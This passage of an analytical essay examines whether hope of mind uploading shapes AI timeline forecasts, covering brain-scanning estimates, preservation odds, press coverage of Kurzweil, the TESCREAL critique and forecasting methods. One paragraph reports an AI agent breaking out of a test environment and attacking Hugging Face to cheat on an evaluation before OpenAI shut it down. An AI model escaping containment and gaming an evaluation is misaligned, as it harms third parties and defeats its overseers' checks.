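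These figures assume that death rates stay as they are. The Social Security Administration also publishes *Cohort Life Tables*, which project future rates for each year of birth. If medicine keeps improving, people will live longer than these figures indicate, especially the young, who have more time to benefit. If Kurzweil is right about longevity escape velocity, the young will live far longer.

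On the other hand, the first emulation would not necessarily make uploading affordable. The LessWrong memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even if they were much faster than those laboratories now use for this work. Scanning a thousand brains in a year would take 16 million. Someone alive at the time of the first upload could easily die while waiting for their own.

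### If superintelligence does the research

Believers can reasonably object that nobody asked the neuroscientists who gave all these dates to assume that a superintelligence would help. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s. If it arrived in 2035, the neuroscientists' median date for human emulation, 2125, would still be ninety years away. Many of them probably extended the present pace of their field, in which fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

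The chance of living until uploading arrives depends heavily on the lag after human-level AI, which is *a* + *b* in the inequality *H* + *a* + *b* < *D*. If human-level AI arrives in 2035 and the lag is five years, uploading arrives in 2040, when the man of 70 has about an even chance of being alive and the man of 50 has almost a nine-in-ten chance. If the lag is forty years, uploading arrives in 2075, and only the youngest of the three has much chance of being alive.

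The LessWrong memo argues that emulation will come too late to make the arrival of advanced AI any safer, but it still supports a short *b*. It estimates that a superintelligence would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, to emulate a human. Software would trace and proofread almost for free. Factories would build thousands of fairly simple microscopes, and about $10 billion of equipment would allow extensive scanning in parallel. Chemical preparation would still take several weeks, however many machines were available.

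This is a strong answer to the objection that brains are too big to scan quickly, because society can build the microscopes if it wants them badly enough. But the memo's estimate is a minimum, and it assumes that most things work the first time.

Schons is more doubtful. He expects AI to speed up some stages enormously, but he describes a chain of dozens of steps that depend on one another, many limited by chemistry. If thirty such steps each needed one two-month experiment, they would last five years even if all the thinking took no time, and fifteen years if each experiment needed three attempts. A superintelligence might merge or skip steps, but nobody knows how many.

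Unknown biology could delay uploading more than scanning could. The memo treats the rules of learning as the critical uncertainty. To find them, researchers might have to grow neurons in dishes for months until they mature, then stimulate them and measure how they change. This would cost about $100 million if a million measurements were enough, or $5–10 billion if a hundred million were needed. Detailed simulations of molecules might replace some of this work, but they currently cost at least a thousand times as much per measurement.

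Small errors in an emulation could matter to the person. Antidepressants, sleep loss and single genetic differences all affect learning or mood, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the right person and then drift, as if permanently on a drug. Testing for this takes time. A computer can simulate a year of a mouse's life in an afternoon, but checking whether a real mouse would have changed in the same way requires keeping one for a year or already having the recordings.

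Researchers also get only one chance to scan a patient's brain. If they discover afterwards that they should have labelled another molecule, they can't repeat the scan, so a careful team would test many mice and perhaps monkeys first. Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid this problem, but according to the memo, even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a non-destructive method, because it would have to extract millions of gigabytes from living tissue without damaging it.

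Uploading could therefore follow superintelligence by a few years or by several decades. If superintelligence comes soon and is good at laboratory work, the neuroscientists' dates are too late. The memo's single year is probably too early for a procedure that a cautious person would agree to undergo.

### Waiting in storage

For a man whose brain is in storage, uploading has to arrive before the storage fails, not before he dies.

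Suppose the man of 70 dies in 2040 under ideal conditions, and the organisation storing his brain has a 1% chance of failing each year. It then has a 70% chance of lasting until 2075 and a 43% chance of lasting until 2125. Multiplying these by the neuroscientists' 40% estimate that structure is enough gives him a 28% chance if someone can emulate individuals by 2075 and a 17% chance if it takes until 2125. The fifty-year delay reduces his chance by about two fifths. Without preservation, he has essentially no chance at either date.

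A person who trusts preservation can therefore want to be uploaded as much as Kurzweil does and still predict that uploading won't arrive until 2125. Critics who want to show that hope biases forecasts would do better to study people who want uploading but haven't arranged to be preserved, since those people need it to arrive within their lifetimes.

Preservation doesn't remove the incentive altogether. Each year in storage adds some risk of bankruptcy, war or neglect, and most people would rather not die in the first place. The 17% figure is also conditional on someone in the future developing the technology and choosing to use it on him.

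Real conditions are usually worse than ideal ones. The practitioners named poor preservation even in good cases, distance from a team and badly performed procedures as the most likely causes of failure. Even if someone cools the body within minutes, most of them thought nearly all of the brain's synapses would become untraceable between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops. A man who dies alone at home on a Friday may not be found until Monday. If only one preservation in four comes close to the ideal, and the rest are worthless, his 17% falls to about 4%.

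## How the hope enters public argument about AI timing

Most people learn about predicted dates for AI from the news, which tends not to distinguish between human-level AI, superintelligence and uploading. A woman of 60 who reads that the singularity will come by 2045 may not know whether to expect a very clever machine, a cure for ageing or a way to live on without a body. The difference matters to her because she would be 79 by then.

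### Kurzweil in the headlines

Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level AI (2029), longevity escape velocity (about 2032), uploading (the end of the 2030s) and the singularity (2045). Short news items seldom have room for all four. Reta's *Un científico anticipó el fin del envejecimiento*, published in the Argentine newspaper Los Andes, has a headline that joins the end of ageing to a millionfold increase in human intelligence "in 19 years". Kurzweil expects medicine to catch up with ageing about thirteen years before the singularity, but readers of the headline will naturally apply the nineteen years to both. A man of 75 would be about 81 when medicine catches up with ageing and 94 at the singularity.

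In *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"), a Popular Mechanics article reprinted in Croatia, Orf (2026) usefully separates the singularity from human-level AI, for which he gives the date 2029. He also writes that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to machines capable of a trillion operations a second, but Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain was 20,000 times higher. Good graphics cards passed a trillion long ago, so a reader who trusted Orf's figure would think the hardware had been ready for years.

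In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026), the reporter Aqsa Qaddus Tahir describes escape velocity as the point at which people stop ageing, and adds that they will then "actively get younger every year". She quotes Kurzweil making a weaker claim, that by 2032 people will "get back at least a year" for each year they live. If they got back exactly a year, they would stop ageing but not grow younger.

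Tahir also writes that ageing can already be controlled, citing in part a trial by Life Biosciences, a Boston company that plans to treat damaged nerves in the eye by partly returning cells to a younger state. A successful trial could save some people's sight, but it would provide little evidence about whether doctors can rejuvenate a whole body, or a brain, by 2032.

Gefen covered the same forecast under a headline in which Kurzweil says "we will defeat aging". The article is much more accurate than the headline, because in it Gefen explains that Kurzweil's actual claim is narrower and that scientists are far from convinced.

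Uploading does not appear in any of these four headlines. Newspaper readers encounter the idea mostly through the word "merge", which can refer to a brain implant that helps a paralysed woman type, a permanent link between a brain and a computer, or the gradual replacement of the brain by a machine. Only gradual replacement would let anyone outlive their body.

In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil and the philosopher Susan Schneider address whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. Kurzweil treats merging as another way for people to expand their thinking, as they already have by putting language into machines. Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Neither gives a date. Fortune identifies Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface company, so his interest in this technology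 is professional as well as personal.

A careful reporter could give all four of Kurzweil's dates in two sentences, naming the event predicted for each, and say in a third sentence that nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain.

### Executives who say it has begun

In 2026, several technology executives described the singularity as already under way. Kahn (2026) defines it in *Welcome to the singularity* as a turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up with. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January.

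Stripe's evidence comes from its own business, where the number of companies incorporating through one of its products more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer earned 50% more than the median new customer a year earlier had at the same stage. These figures suggest that AI has made it much easier to start a company. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers addressing more than 370 open problems, which is better evidence that AI is speeding up science. Neither development involves ageing or brain scanning.

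Altman's remark that "we are now in the singularity" came out shortly after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who doubted that the incident proved the singularity had arrived. The agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

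Quiroz-Gutierrez also points out that Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break, while Altman thinks the change begins with people still in control and daily life still looking normal. In Altman's version, each new ability can count as another sign that the singularity has arrived, which makes his claim very hard to refute. His singularity is also not the one Kurzweil forecast for 2045, although a reader who sees the same word in both accounts could easily think that forecast had come true nineteen years early.

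Musk and Altman have talked about people eventually having to merge with computers. According to Kahn, they see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Someone could accept that argument without wanting to extend their own life.

### The charge that the hope steers the industry

Some critics think the hope of escaping death helps to explain why companies are building such machines at all. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

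- transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism;
- cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through the universe;
- rationalism, the movement around LessWrong;
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in membership and ideas, inherit much from twentieth-century eugenics, and supply the motive for building human-level AI. In their view, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from harms that AI companies already cause. These include exploiting the workers who label data, reproducing prejudice and concentrating power. They also argue on engineering grounds that developers should build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is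 supposed to do everything.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, argues that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies rest on bad science. He also argues that the promise of overcoming every limit, including death, gives them an excuse to keep accumulating money and power.

Altman is the critics' best example. Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review in 2018 that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading, and that he assumed his own brain would be uploaded. In July 2026 Altman said of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life". There are also institutional links. DeepMind's founders approached the investor Peter Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity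 Institute, and he became one of their first backers.

The hope of uploading helped bring people and money into the field, but it is much harder to show that it drives the industry now. Even if every executive stopped wanting to live forever, the companies would still expect to earn a great deal by automating office work, and they would still fear being overtaken. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way. He might still believe that an upload could be conscious, but he does not seem to be planning to upload himself, and Microsoft is building advanced AI anyway.

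Defenders of the seven movements reply that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, clearly falls under the label. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he called for a moratorium on superintelligence. He preferred that word to "pause" because a pause implies that development will resume by itself, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case to lift it. Yudkowsky, who wants a ban, and Altman, who heads a company trying to build superintelligence, fall under the same label, so a voter can't tell from it what any of the three would do.

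Gebru and Torres answer that the three still share the premise that superintelligence is coming and matters more than anything else. That is a fair description of what they have in common. But the premise may be true, and a shared intellectual ancestry is poor evidence against it.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a more direct test of the claim about present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of concern. The experiments do not show whether such warnings draw research funding or legislators' time, both of which are limited, away from present harms. They also tested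 only fear of AI, and hopes of immortality might affect people differently.

### What current forecasts rest on

Uploading does not appear in three accounts of AI forecasting, although one would expect traces of it in forecasters' methods if the hope of uploading drove AI timelines. The first, a summary by Sarma and colleagues, lists expert surveys, prediction markets, scenario analysis and models that project trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing used to train AI. The others are the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its latest survey and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

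Some forecasters start from measurements of what AI can do. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project used these measurements in its original model of when a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports improvements to the model and slightly earlier dates.

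A simplified calculation shows how the method works. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. If AI can replace programmers once it can complete tasks that take a person a month, about 167 working hours, the task length has to double just under six times. That would happen in spring 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in autumn 2029 if it doubles every seven. If the threshold is instead a task that takes a person a year, or 2,000 working hours, the dates are mid-2029 and autumn 2031.

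A modeller who wanted an early date could choose the easier target and the faster doubling, which would bring the forecast forward by about three and a half years. That would barely change a 40-year-old modeller's chance of living to see the result.

Surveys leave more room for hope because respondents need not show how they reached their answers. The table gives several recent medians.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Median date |
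|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | A system that passes four tests, including one of robotics | 2033 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI able to take over the world and double the pace of science | 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if it comes this century |
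| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it comes this century |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which published them in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The institute's criteria are demanding. A commercial system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

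News reports can easily omit the condition "if it comes this century". The median expert gave only an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Multiplying that by the 50% conditional chance for 2050 gives about 40%. The conditional chance for 2065 was 75%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is rough, but it shows that "experts predict 2050" overstates their confidence.

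The panel may also be too cautious. An earlier report on it, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives a median expert estimate of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A proof made with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. In mathematics, at least, the leaders' view of the pace has proved more accurate.

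AI researchers have also made forecasts that were too late. According to 80,000 Hours, those surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. A desire to be uploaded soon cannot explain this error, because it would bias forecasts toward earlier dates.

Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' explanations for their forecasts. A researcher could search these for mentions of ageing, immortality or uploading, and check whether panelists who raised these topics gave earlier dates. Panelists might hide such a motive or be unaware of it, so finding nothing would be only moderate evidence of its absence.

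### Staff at an AI company and everyone else

People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of those staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

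*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The researchers fed people's answers into an economic model, which gave a median growth rate for 2030 of 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for the public. The American economy would double in a little over four years at the first rate and in about thirteen at the second.

Anthropic staff and other adults had similar views of what AI could already do, so the staff were not simply better informed about its present abilities. But among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains much of the disagreement. Selection probably contributes too, because people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic.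 Money may also contribute, since employees of AI companies often own shares. The wish to survive explains the disagreement poorly, because for most people of working age a breakthrough in 2040 would do nearly as well as one in 2030.

### Early dates dismissed by motive

The uploading hope also distorts the debate when critics use it to avoid the evidence for early dates. Kurzweil wants to live forever and Altman once paid to have his brain preserved, but a critic cannot conclude from this that advanced AI must be far away, because their hopes do not affect METR's measurements. Becker's criticism is stronger because, besides discussing billionaires' fear of dying, he argues that exponential trends run out, which does bear on the date.

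Commercial motives can also tempt writers to dismiss a prediction without assessing the argument for it. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) rejects the prospect of human extinction because "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". He then promises "the most magical age in human history", a prediction that many companies also have a commercial interest in promoting. Applied consistently, his rule would discount both predictions and give the reader no reason to favor either.

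Even if the hope of uploading biases forecasts, the bias would often be too small to support the critics' argument. Suppose one forecaster in five hopes to be uploaded and gives a date fifteen years too early as a result. Correcting for this would move the group's average by three years. For bias to turn an average of 2060 into 2030, the whole group, including the many who expect AI to kill them, would have to be thirty years too early on average.

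Critics also apply the suspicion unevenly. A 45-year-old panelist who gives 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's version of human-level AI expects it to arrive when he is 69. If a date within the forecaster's lifetime is suspect, his is too, and it fits the story of a rescue just before death better than 2030 does. Yet people usually cite dates like 2050 as the sober alternative.

Late dates can also be convenient, because an official who expects AI in 2060 can leave the problem to a successor. Ord told Wiblin that broad uncertainty does not entitle anyone to choose the timeline that suits them. His own median estimate is 2038, but he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he thinks governments should prepare for both early and late arrival.

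A forecaster's motive matters when the forecaster offers nothing that others can check. Company leaders, for example, often hint at what their unreleased systems can do. 80,000 Hours advises against ignoring these leaders completely, because they see the next generation of AI first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It also warns that they want to raise money. Outsiders can't see the systems, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker, and the speaker's interests are part of the evidence.

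### Reading a forecast

Readers of an AI forecast should first check which event it predicts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task 69 years before the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar. Ord compares a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job, and thinks it might need six months to twenty years to reach a senior level, depending on the occupation. Someone who hopes to be uploaded would have to allow for a similar delay in the laboratory, plus the time needed for experiments on brains.

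Growth in computing power and in the length of software tasks that AI can complete is relevant to when AI will be able to do a programmer's work, but a date for uploading needs evidence about preserving tissue, scanning it and making the resulting model behave like a particular person. If an article gives a date for uploading and discusses only computer chips and chatbots, its author has assumed that AI will solve those problems.

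It also helps to ask what would make the forecaster change the date. The median date among Metaculus forecasters moved earlier by decades after 2020, then later by two years in the year to February 2026. In 1999, according to Orf, Kurzweil was already predicting human-level AI for 2029, and he has kept that date. Keeping a date is not a fault in itself, since the first forecast may be right, but he should be able to name a result that would have changed his mind, such as computing prices that stopped falling or AI systems that stopped improving.

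A reader could ask someone who forecasts when uploading will arrive whether he would keep the same date if a doctor told him he had five years to live. The diagnosis would give him a strong reason to want uploading sooner, but it would not be evidence about how fast anyone can scan a brain.
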